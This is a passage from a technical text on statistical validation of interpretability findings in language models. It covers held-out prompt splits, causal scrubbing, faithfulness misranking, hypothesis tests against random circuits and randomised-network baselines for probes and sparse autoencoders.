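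ARC's 23 bits, which cover the gates that had to match, also leave out the choice of which patterns to look for. If the analyst had considered 1,000 kinds of pattern, naming the three in the explanation would add about 30 bits. The total of 53 would still be about half that of the next-best explanation. If two explanations differed by only a few bits, the same omission could determine which had the lower total.

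## Testing a circuit on prompts and interventions not used to find it

An analyst who scores the chosen circuit on prompts that played no part in choosing it does not need a penalty, which would require counting the circuits the search could have returned or fixing a code for describing them. With 1,000 independent prompts, the margin is 0.04 however large the search was. But this guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt and ablation in the test, so a good result may be weak evidence of how the circuit performs on other phrasings or under other interventions.

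### Splitting the prompts three ways

In most searches, a program picks edges at different thresholds or settings, and the researchers then pick one of the resulting circuits. Each of these two steps needs its own set of prompts, and the final score needs a third.

Suppose that researchers want a circuit for IOI. They first write down their claim, including the range of sentences it covers, the ablation method, the scoring metric and the largest circuit they would accept. They then divide their prompts into discovery, validation and test sets. They run the search on the discovery set at 20 thresholds, which gives 20 circuits, then score all 20 on the validation set and pick the best. They don't report that circuit's validation score as the result, because the best score of 20 is too high on average. They fix the circuit and the scoring code, run the circuit once on the test set, and publish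 that score with its confidence interval, even if it is disappointing.

The split works only if the sets are separate in the ways that matter for the claim. If the same donor prompts appear in all three sets, the circuit may suit those particular donors. If the claim covers many phrasings, researchers should assign each template to a single set, so 15 templates leave only five per set. If errors within a template have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, five templates provide the equivalent of at most 50 independent sentences, however many sentences they generate, and the margin for a single circuit is at least 0.17.

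### Reusing the test set

The guarantee no longer holds once researchers look at the test score, change the circuit and test again. Suppose they will publish a circuit only if it matches the network's answer on at least 85 of 100 test prompts, and every circuit they can find matches it on 80% of prompts overall. The first circuit has a 13% chance of passing. If they revise the circuit after each failure and the new circuit's errors are unrelated to the old one's, the chance that at least one passes is about 50% within five attempts and 75% within ten. If each revision changed only a few edges, the new circuit would make mostly the same errors, so the chance would rise more slowly.

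Revising a circuit in response to test results is riskier than testing a fixed list, because the pool then includes every circuit that other results would have led to. If the researchers learn only whether each circuit passed, ten rounds of testing could lead to at most 1,023 different circuits (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 512). With 1,000 test prompts, the earlier bound for a pool gives a margin of 0.07, compared with 0.05 for ten circuits fixed in advance. If they see the exact score each time, each round has 1,001 possible results, so there are about 10²⁷ possible circuits and the margin rises to 0.18. These are worst cases, but they show why it helps to see as little of the test results as possible.

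The simplest remedy is to generate a new test set after each look at the results. If the claim covers many phrasings, the new set needs new templates, because a template that has influenced a revision belongs in the validation set. Public test sets have the same problem on a larger scale, since every group that tunes its method on them adds to the number of looks.

### An example of separate selection and measurement

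In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed language models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had occurred more often. They wanted to know which letters the models attend to when answering. Many attention heads have other functions, and averaging over all heads would have obscured the pattern, so they had to choose heads before measuring them.

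They split the conversations into odd- and even-numbered halves. In one half, they ranked the heads of five layers by their attention to the letters and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention. They measured the attention of those heads in the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The attention was concentrated on the first and last letters, whether or not the model had reasoned in writing before answering.

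In a second experiment, each conversation contained ten games, and the earlier games were in the model's context while it played the later ones. Xue and colleagues kept all ten games from a conversation in the same half. Splitting the data game by game would have put related games in both halves.

Two halves were enough because a fixed rule turned each ranking into a single set of heads. If the researchers had tried several cut-offs and kept the one with the clearest pattern, they would have needed a third set of prompts. Both halves used the same prompt wording, so the split guards against sampling luck but not against a pattern that depends on the wording. For the paper's examples of written reasoning, the researchers again used heads chosen on the opposite half. But they hand-picked these examples as illustrations, and they caution that the examples don't show how often models reason this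 way.

### Prompts off the template

Researchers can test a circuit with new names in the same templates to check whether its score depended on the particular prompts sampled, and with new templates to check how broadly the claim about the circuit holds. Suppose a circuit scores 0.95 on the prompts used to find it, 0.85 on new prompts from the same templates and 0.50 on other phrasings. A larger discovery set would probably reduce the first drop, of 0.10, but would not reduce the second, of 0.35, unless it included other phrasings.

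Drops of the second kind are common, as Rai and colleagues found when they tested circuits on other variants of the same task. Their 32 variants included seven of IOI, such as versions with three people or the passive voice. They also measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of top edges found in both circuits as a proportion of those found in either. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.55 share 71% of their edges. Overlap is therefore a poor substitute for running each circuit on the other variant's prompts.

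Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested the IOI circuit on prompts that break the assumptions of its supposed algorithm. For instance, an algorithm that looks for the name occurring once should fail if both names occur twice. They found that the circuit generalised "surprisingly well", reusing all its components and only adding input edges. This is compatible with the failures that Rai and colleagues measured, because a list of heads can remain correct for a new phrasing while a list of edges lacks the extra inputs that the phrasing requires. An ablation test of the edges would then give a low score.

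Translating prompts into another language tests a circuit more strictly than rephrasing them. Researchers could keep only the circuits, or parts of circuits, that hold in several languages, an approach known as triangulation. The reasoning is that an accident of English wording is unlikely to recur in Chinese.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features involved in translation in two Google models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. It used four combinations of source language, target language and prompt language, drawn from English, Chinese and Japanese. Each combination gave between 42 and 83 features in Gemma 2 and between 45 and 206 in Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four combinations. Chance can hardly explain this overlap. Even if the Gemma 2 features had been drawn at random from a dictionary of only 1,000, the four combinations would share about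 0.01 features on average.

But a feature could recur because it responds to requests for translation, without affecting the output. The study therefore also tests whether a feature that appears to start translation still has a causal effect when the languages change. Without this test, triangulation will select features that reliably correlate with translation but don't cause it.

Testing a circuit in a second language can also reject sound explanations. *What, Where, and How* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models reuse circuits for syntax that languages share and have separate components for syntax unique to one language. Subject–verb agreement, which *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studied in English and Spanish, is a reasonable candidate for a shared circuit. But a circuit for a construction that only English has would fail the test even if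 it were correct. The amount of sharing also depends on the model. When *What, Where, and How* compared models of computer code, the same formal languages shared the most across models, but how much they shared differed. Failure in a second language is therefore evidence against a claim about language in general, but not against a claim about English.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation test checks only where a mechanism is, so a circuit can pass even if the researchers are wrong about what its parts do. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a test that also checks this interpretation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say the test covers what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

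The researchers write their hypothesis as a diagram in which each node corresponds to part of the network and has a stated meaning. For example, the hypothesis might be that a group of heads in GPT-2 Small carries the identity of the repeated name and nothing else that matters. The researchers start at the output and work backwards. At each node, they randomly pick another prompt that gives the node's stated meaning the same value. If the repeated name is John, they can use any other sentence that repeats John. They take that node's signal from the new prompt, then repeat the procedure for the nodes that feed into it. Parts of the network that the diagram leaves out get their signals from prompts picked without this restriction. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should barely change the network's average loss.

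Suppose the heads carry the position of the repeated name and not its identity. An ordinary ablation test would not reveal the mistake, because it leaves heads inside the circuit running normally. Causal scrubbing would reveal it, because many of the swapped signals would come from sentences with John in a different position, and the network would start to choose the wrong name.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The usual score is the share of loss recovered,

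(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss),

where the random loss is what remains after shuffling the network's outputs among the prompts. With an original loss of 1, a random loss of 5 and a scrubbed loss of 2, the score is 75%.

A wrong hypothesis can still get a high score. If the swaps raise the loss on one prompt from 1 to 3 and lower it on another from 3 to 1, the average is unchanged and the score is 100%. Comparing the losses prompt by prompt would reveal these changes, as would measuring the KL divergence between the original and scrubbed predictions.

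The test also can't distinguish two hypotheses whose nodes always give the same outputs for the same inputs. A reader's comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* pointed out that this limit is narrower than it sounds. Quicksort and mergesort both return a sorted list, so the test can't distinguish them if the hypothesis has a single "sort" node. But if the hypothesis divides quicksort into its steps, a network that uses mergesort will fail the test.

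A vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps. In the extreme case, a diagram with one node for the entire network allows swaps only between prompts with the same output. A high score is therefore good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps that could have lowered it. Researchers also have to decide whether the parts they call unimportant should all get their signals from one random prompt or from several. Using separate prompts makes the test stricter because it breaks up combinations of signals that normally occur together.

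Causal scrubbing doesn't prevent over-fitting through selection. Researchers who revise a diagram until it recovers more loss are selecting among diagrams, so they need new prompts for the final score, just as they would with ACDC.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

When researchers swap signals, the parts inside a circuit still compute, but they receive a mixture of signals from different prompts that may never occur together in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Chuqin Geng and colleagues, October 2026) calls this context distortion and investigates whether the resulting scores can lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits.

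The study covers 14 tasks. Four are in pretrained language models with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. The other ten are in small models with known mechanisms, from the InterpBench collection. Geng and colleagues ran four methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges) 30 times each on every task, with 100 discovery prompts per run. They made every circuit the same size as the published or known one, so that no circuit could score better just by being larger.

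They then scored the 1,680 resulting circuits on two sets of prompts. On 100 validation prompts, they measured faithfulness by KL divergence. On 100 different test prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, while resampling everything outside the circuit from three donors per prompt. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. A pair of circuits from the same method and task counts as misranked if the circuit that is more faithful on the validation prompts does worse on the test prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks, for three ways of ablating on the validation prompts.

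| Search method | Resampling | Average signal | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All four | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

The InterpBench models had lower rates, of 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%. Under resampling in the language-model tasks, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the probability difference misranked 17.6%, close to the 18.0% for KL.

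Reversals also occurred without any search. Geng and colleagues took the published and known circuits and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in each with components from outside the circuit. Under resampling, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the language-model task. The published circuit for Python documentation gave the network's answer on only 34% of the test prompts, and circuits of the same size found by ACDC and Edge-SP averaged higher.

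### How much of this could be noise

Sampling noise could explain much of the resampling column. Except for acronyms, 100 prompts with three donors give 300 answers per circuit, so the smallest possible gap between two circuits is 0.33 percentage points. The study required no minimum gap, and the median gap among the 959 misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. The gap was 5 points or more in 36 of the misranked pairs, or 0.7% of all 5,316 pairs.

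When two circuits are equally good, chance determines which scores higher on the test prompts, so the KL ranking will differ from the test ranking about half the time. If the test scores had ordered 36% of the pairs at random and KL had ordered all the others correctly, the two rankings would have differed on 18% of pairs, as observed. Near-ties were certainly common. The 30 circuits that EAP-IG found for Greater-Than averaged 99.70% accuracy, or about one wrong answer in 300, which left very little room for their scores to differ.

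Even a gap of 5 points can be noise if the circuits are poor. Heavily edited IOI circuits matched the network's answer about half the time. For two such circuits with unrelated errors, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the three donors give independent results and 7 if they always give the same result. So some of the 333 edited pairs with gaps that large under resampling may be ranked in the wrong order.

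Replacing signals with averages or zeros gave higher misranking rates than resampling for every search method. Noise in the test can't explain this, because the test results are the same in every column. Some of the gaps under zero ablation are also too large to be noise. Among edited Greater-Than circuits, the misranked share rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, and the circuit that KL preferred was worse by 25.5 points on average. This is good evidence that the choice of ablation can determine which circuit ranks higher.

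This comparison is weaker evidence about which ablation is right, because the test itself uses resampling. That gave faithfulness under resampling an advantage, since the circuits faced the same kind of disturbance in both measurements. If the test had used zero ablation, the resampling column might have looked worst. The test also isn't a neutral measure of the mechanism, because a circuit could do well by tolerating donor signals. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures agreement in behaviour, which a circuit can achieve without containing the real mechanism.

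Sometimes the two measures rank circuits in opposite orders and neither is mistaken. Suppose that on one prompt the network gives Mary a probability of 0.55 and John 0.45. Circuit W gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. W's KL divergence is much lower, at 0.007 compared with 0.69 for B. But B does better on the answer test, because its top answer is Mary, the same as the network's, while W's is John. Which circuit is worse depends on whether the researchers claim to explain the network's probabilities or its top answer.

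### Restoring the intact signals

To test whether context distortion causes the reversals, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 points. The worse circuit had to score better on KL on both the validation and test prompts, which excludes pairs that were misranked by chance on one sample. They did not measure the circuits' behaviour on a second sample, so they may have misidentified the worse circuit in some pairs. The average gap was 3.36 points, but four acronym pairs account for almost half of the total gap.

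For each pair, they left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the signals from outside the circuits to their values in the intact network on the same prompt. They grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them and restored 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 5% of the groups, with ten attempts at each level. An attempt succeeded if, with the same groups restored, the better circuit had the lower KL on both the validation prompts and the test prompts.

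At least one attempt succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the original ablation was resampling. Restoring 5% of the groups was enough for 60 pairs, and a typical successful restoration of that size involved one receiving component and 17 connections. Over-fitting to the validation prompts does not explain most of the successes. With 80% of the groups restored, all 92 pairs that succeeded on the validation prompts also succeeded on the test prompts, and with 5% restored, 60 of 72 did.

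The result shows that KL rankings can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit, but not how often context distortion caused the original reversals. Each pair was given up to 50 attempts, and a close ranking might change after almost any disturbance. A restored signal may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed. The study had no matched random controls and restored signals only for pairs that KL had ranked wrongly. If the same 50 attempts also reversed most of the correct rankings, the figure of 96 would show only that KL rankings are easy to change.

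Rescoring the same circuits on 10,000 new test prompts would largely show which differences between their scores are noise. For a circuit that agrees with the network 99% of the time, the standard error would fall from about 1 percentage point to 0.1. Most of the pairs that now differ by two answers would then either show a clear difference or turn out to be ties.

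## Comparing a circuit with random circuits and random networks

A score of 0.85 on new prompts is hard to judge without knowing how well a wrong circuit would have done. Researchers therefore compare the score with a null distribution, the scores they would expect if their claim were false. They build this distribution in two ways, to answer different questions.

One test compares a circuit's score with the scores of random circuits of the same size in the same network. This shows whether these particular edges matter or whether any similar number of edges would do about as well. A second test runs the method that found the circuit on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so if the method finds an equally good explanation in them, its score on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second, because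 some edges affect the output more than others even in a random network, and a well-chosen circuit there could easily beat random ones.

### Three tests against an ideal circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed five tests and applied them to six circuits that other researchers had published or built. Three of the tests check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one.

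The equivalence test is based on the idea that a circuit that reproduces the model should do better than the model on about half of all prompts. The circuit fails if the actual share is clearly below 40% or above 60%.

For the independence test, the researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remaining network's scores should be independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts. They measure dependence with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, then shuffle the scores many times to see how large the statistic would be by chance.

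The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Nobody knows in advance which edges are unnecessary, so the researchers add some by attaching a random path to the circuit. They then remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives a reference distribution. Removing an edge of the original circuit should change the score more than about 90% of these removals do. An edge that falls clearly short of this threshold counts as unnecessary.

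Two of the six circuits came from Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so their mechanisms are known. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 Small. The other two circuits are in small transformers. One continues repeated sequences (induction), and the other completes Python documentation strings (docstrings).

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | p-value for independence | Unnecessary edges |
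|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Same score as the model by design | 1.000 | None found |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | None found |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | Found |
| Greater-Than | 7% | 0.000 | Found |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Contradictory reports |

A p-value below 0.05 means that the circuit fails the independence test. The Tracr circuits passed all three tests, and the induction circuit failed only equivalence. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. The main text reports that the docstring circuit passed minimality, but the appendix reports that it failed, with fewer than half of its edges clearly different from the random ones.

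The failures on the equivalence test are clear, but they are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the test measures only how often a circuit does worse, not by how much. A circuit fails if it is slightly worse on every prompt but can pass with large errors in both directions.

The minimality failures matter more in practice, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

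The null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes more easily when the sample is small. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences. The induction circuit's measured dependence was 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, so it may have passed partly because the test had less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a flawed circuit passes these two tests.

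### Two tests against random circuits

The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. How researchers draw the random circuits largely determines how hard these tests are to pass. If they picked 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges with equal probability, fewer than one circuit in a hundred would contain a complete path from input to output. Nearly all the random circuits would do no better than an empty circuit. Shi and colleagues avoid this by adding whole random paths, one at a time, until each circuit is large enough.

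The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. Researchers can make the test harder by giving the random circuits more edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that had 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits that had 90%.

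The 90% figure doesn't show that the small circuit is close to the full model. If each edge had a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, only about one random circuit in 1,300 would contain all 68 edges of a given circuit, so almost every large random circuit lacks at least one edge that the small one has. The result does show that missing a few important edges causes a lot of damage.

Shi and colleagues derive a stricter prediction from the same reasoning. If a circuit contains exactly what the task needs, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they happen to contain all of it. The induction circuit came closer to this prediction than the docstring circuit did.

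The partial necessity test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of the same size. Shi and colleagues report results for the four circuits that did not come from Tracr. When they drew the random circuits from the rest of the network, ablating the real circuit always did more damage. When they drew them from the whole network, this was true of every circuit except docstring.

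However, damage proved to be an unreliable measure. With replacement signals from donor prompts, ablating the entire network did *less* damage on IOI and Greater-Than than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement signals come from other prompts.

### Later uses of the random-circuit comparison

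Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used the sufficiency test to check a new search method. The method splits each signal into the part that comes from a chosen attention head and the part that doesn't, then follows both parts through the network. Their circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's nodes. Hsu and colleagues describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than the random ones, but 80% is the threshold they set for the test and doesn't measure the margin.

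In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 Small until only a small, faithful circuit remained. The program then found circuits for seven behaviours it had not been trained on. The circuit for gendered pronouns scored 0.997 for faithfulness with 628 edges, and the circuit for a simple syllogism scored 0.826 with 1,175. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours. The full network scored within 0.05 of zero on each behaviour after Khadka ablated the circuit the program had found for it.

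These results show that not just any few hundred edges would suffice. But a score of 0.00 is no better than an empty circuit's, so beating it is a minimal requirement. Khadka also compared the program's circuits with a harder baseline, circuits built from the same number of EAP-IG's top-ranked edges. The program's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours, three of which it had trained on. This is better evidence that the program added something to the ranking it started from.

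### When a search chose the circuit

The usual test compares one chosen circuit with many random ones. In both of these studies, the researchers had already selected the circuit for its faithfulness. Hsu and colleagues built some circuits from whole heads and others from heads at particular positions in the sentence, then tested the most faithful one for each task. Khadka kept the best of sixteen attempts. The program measured faithfulness after every removal, so finding a circuit for one behaviour took about 2,500 measurements.

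In an earlier example, an analyst tested 1,000 circuits, each with a true score of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.03, and reported a winner at about 0.90. A score of 0.90 beats 99.96% of random circuits, but the best of 1,000 such circuits scores at least that high about 35% of the time. If a circuit only had to beat 99% of random circuits, the winner would pass almost every time, even though its edges were no better than any others.

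Luck cannot explain gaps as large as Khadka's. Selection matters more when the chosen circuit scores only slightly higher than the random circuits, or when researchers report its percentile without the scores.

The repair is to give the null trials the same opportunities as the real search. If the researchers examined 1,000 circuits and kept the best, each null trial should also draw 1,000 random circuits and keep the best. The researchers repeat this B times and count the number b of null winners that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is then

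(b + 1) / (B + 1).

With 99 null trials, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. In the example, about 35 of the 99 null winners would score at least 0.90, so the p-value would be about 0.36.

This comparison suits a search that picks circuits at random, but ACDC uses the result of each ablation to decide what to test next. For a fair null trial, researchers have to break the link between the edges and the behaviour, then rerun the whole program. They could randomise the network's weights, or have the search match outputs shuffled among the prompts. The null trial should also include every choice made by hand. If the researchers tried five thresholds and two metrics on the real network, they should try all ten combinations in each null trial.

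Scoring the selected circuit on new prompts takes less compute than running null trials, and it removes the part of the score that came from luck on the search prompts. It doesn't replace the null trials, though, because a very large pool may contain circuits that reproduce the network's output on any prompt without being the network's mechanism, and a powerful search may find them. Researchers can combine the two methods by scoring the circuits from both the real search and the null trials on new prompts.

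### False discovery rates for individual edges

Researchers may also want to know which edges of a circuit matter. If they test thousands of edges without correcting for multiple comparisons, many useless ones will pass by chance, as in the earlier regression.

The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use in their minimality test, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false positive. With 32,000 edges and a significance level of 0.05, each edge would need a p-value below about 0.0000016, and many real edges would fail the test.

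A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the discoveries. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) uses the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With m tests and a target rate α, the analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m, and accepts the first i edges. In a search that accepts 68 of 32,000 edges at a 5% rate, the p-values must be below about 0.0001, which is 68 times the Bonferroni threshold. On average, about three of the 68 edges would be false.

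The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Edge effects measured on the same prompts may not meet this condition. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), a study of connections between neurons, uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence between tests but divides the threshold by about log m + 0.58, or about 11 for 32,000 edges.

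The analyst also has to choose a sensible null hypothesis for each edge. Burns and colleagues test which input features matter to a model's prediction. They point out that a neural network's output depends at least slightly on every feature, so the null hypothesis that a feature has no effect is always false. The same is probably true of most edges in GPT-2 Small. With enough prompts, an analyst who tested each edge against zero would find nearly all of them significant, however small their effects. Burns and colleagues instead test whether the output is extreme compared with the outputs the model gives when the feature is replaced with plausible but uninformative values. Shi and colleagues' minimality test similarly compares each edge with randomly added ones.

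ACDC has a further problem, because each of its tests depends on earlier results. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that controls the false discovery rate when the number of hypotheses depends on the data. They apply it to searches for patterns in the behaviour of generative models, so using it for circuits would require defining a suitable test for each edge.

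Controlling the false discovery rate limits the false edges in a circuit but not the missing ones. The backup heads in the IOI circuit, for example, become important only when other heads are absent, so tests of one edge at a time could easily miss them. A circuit whose edges are nearly all real could therefore still be unfaithful.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods produce similar false findings.

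For a demonstration, they set the weights of BERT, a language model, at random and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then averaged the network's signals over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions in which the signals vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

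These two findings probably have different causes. With 300 sentences there are up to 299 principal components, and testing all of them at the 5% level would give about 15 significant correlations by chance, which is the same problem as in the salmon study. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss as chance, because the researchers measured it by cross-validation. A random network still gives each word its own signal, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words the sentence contained, and words such as "terrible" predict sentiment.

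In the paper's Appendix A, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose rerunning the whole method on randomised networks, so that each null trial includes the search, and calculating a p-value with the formula above. They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | What they randomised | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
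| Sentiment, 1,000 sentences | BERT | All weights | None |
| Parts of speech, 500 sentences | BERT | All weights | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Everything except the word embeddings | Final layers |

The sentiment result shows how much the choice of null matters. Every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, yet none was significantly better than the random networks. In the last task, the embeddings alone already predicted locations much better than guessing, and the final layers improved on the random baseline by about 25 standard deviations. (The paper's R² values for this task are inconsistent. It says that the random layers made locations harder to predict, but gives 0.12 for the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers.)

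The paper goes too far in claiming that no dead salmon artefacts can remain when the test randomises all the weights, since a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive in up to one in 20 cases where there is no real effect. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would count a p-value of 0.048 as significant only if all 12 layers had p-values that low. The parts-of-speech result for the middle layers may well be real, but 20 random networks are too few to establish it after correcting for the number of layers.

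All three experiments use probes, and the test would need adapting for circuits. A random network cannot identify the correct name, so its average logit difference on IOI sentences is close to zero. The usual faithfulness score divides by the gap between the full network and the empty circuit, which would also be close to zero, so tiny changes could produce very large scores. Researchers would need a measure that is stable in both trained and random networks, such as the share of prompts on which the circuit and its own network rank the same token first.

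Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting these artefacts "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that many explanations are not identifiable.

Researchers studying probes made similar comparisons earlier. Studies in 2018 and 2019 found that probes could recover surprisingly accurate information from randomised networks. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. Hewitt and Liang judged a probe by how much better it did on the real task than on the control task. Description-length probes were another response to the same concern.

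### Sparse autoencoders and alignment maps

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network comparison to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then explained 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

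In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, and the scores were near chance. The metric can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it could not show what training had added. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits earlier work where such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

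Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks with another measure, which calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features still responded to one word or a few. Explanations of these features can be accurate, since it is easy to check that a feature responds to the word *the*, but they describe the input more than anything the network has learned.

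Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction in the network's signals. They fixed one of these at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 on a probing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

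The "Soft-Frozen Decoder", one of the restricted versions, is less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated, learned direction. This leaves considerable room for training, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than the good scores of the versions with fully fixed parts.

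Alignment maps, which match a network's signals to the variables of a proposed algorithm, can fail in a more extreme way. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing alignment methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. This can happen when researchers don't restrict the form of the map. If a random network's signals still contain enough information to reconstruct the sentence, an unrestricted map can compute which name occurs twice. The network then appears to contain a variable for the repeated name, although the map computed it. Restricting the map, for example to rotations, makes this harder. Researchers can then check how well maps with the same restriction do on random networks.

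### A random network also computes something

Heap and colleagues raise a possible reply to results like theirs. A random network still transforms its input, and it may preserve or even amplify structure already in the text. An autoencoder that finds this structure may be describing the random network correctly, so the finding doesn't prove that the structure is an artifact of the method.

How much this reply helps depends on what researchers claim. A probe that succeeds on both trained and random networks supports the claim that sentiment can be read from the signals of both, but it is not evidence that training taught the network to represent sentiment. To show that a network *uses* the information, researchers also need a further test, such as changing the signal and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

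The same distinction applies to circuits. In a random network, a few edges might carry most of the influence on the output, and a circuit made of those edges would faithfully describe that network. It would not be a circuit for indirect object identification, because the random network cannot do the task. If a search found equally faithful circuits in trained and random versions of GPT-2 Small, the circuit in the trained model might still be correct, but its faithfulness would not be evidence that it explains the learned behaviour.

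Researchers can also randomise only the parts of a network whose training they want to test. Keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising the other layers, as in the test with place names, shows what training those layers adds. The size of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that trained networks resembled networks with random weights of the same mean and variance more closely than they resembled their own untrained versions. Researchers who compare a trained network only with its untrained version could therefore attribute to learning a difference that comes partly from the size of the weights.

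## Repeating the search and finding rival circuits

A circuit can beat every random circuit even if the search picked many of its edges by chance. Researchers can check for this by running the search again on other prompts. If the second run returns mostly different edges, the first circuit's edges are less certain than one would think from its score. The two circuits may also be equally good, in which case rerunning the search can't show which one the network uses.

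### Treating a search as an estimator

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate, and statisticians judge it partly by how much its estimates vary from sample to sample. A circuit search is an estimator that turns prompts into a set of edges.

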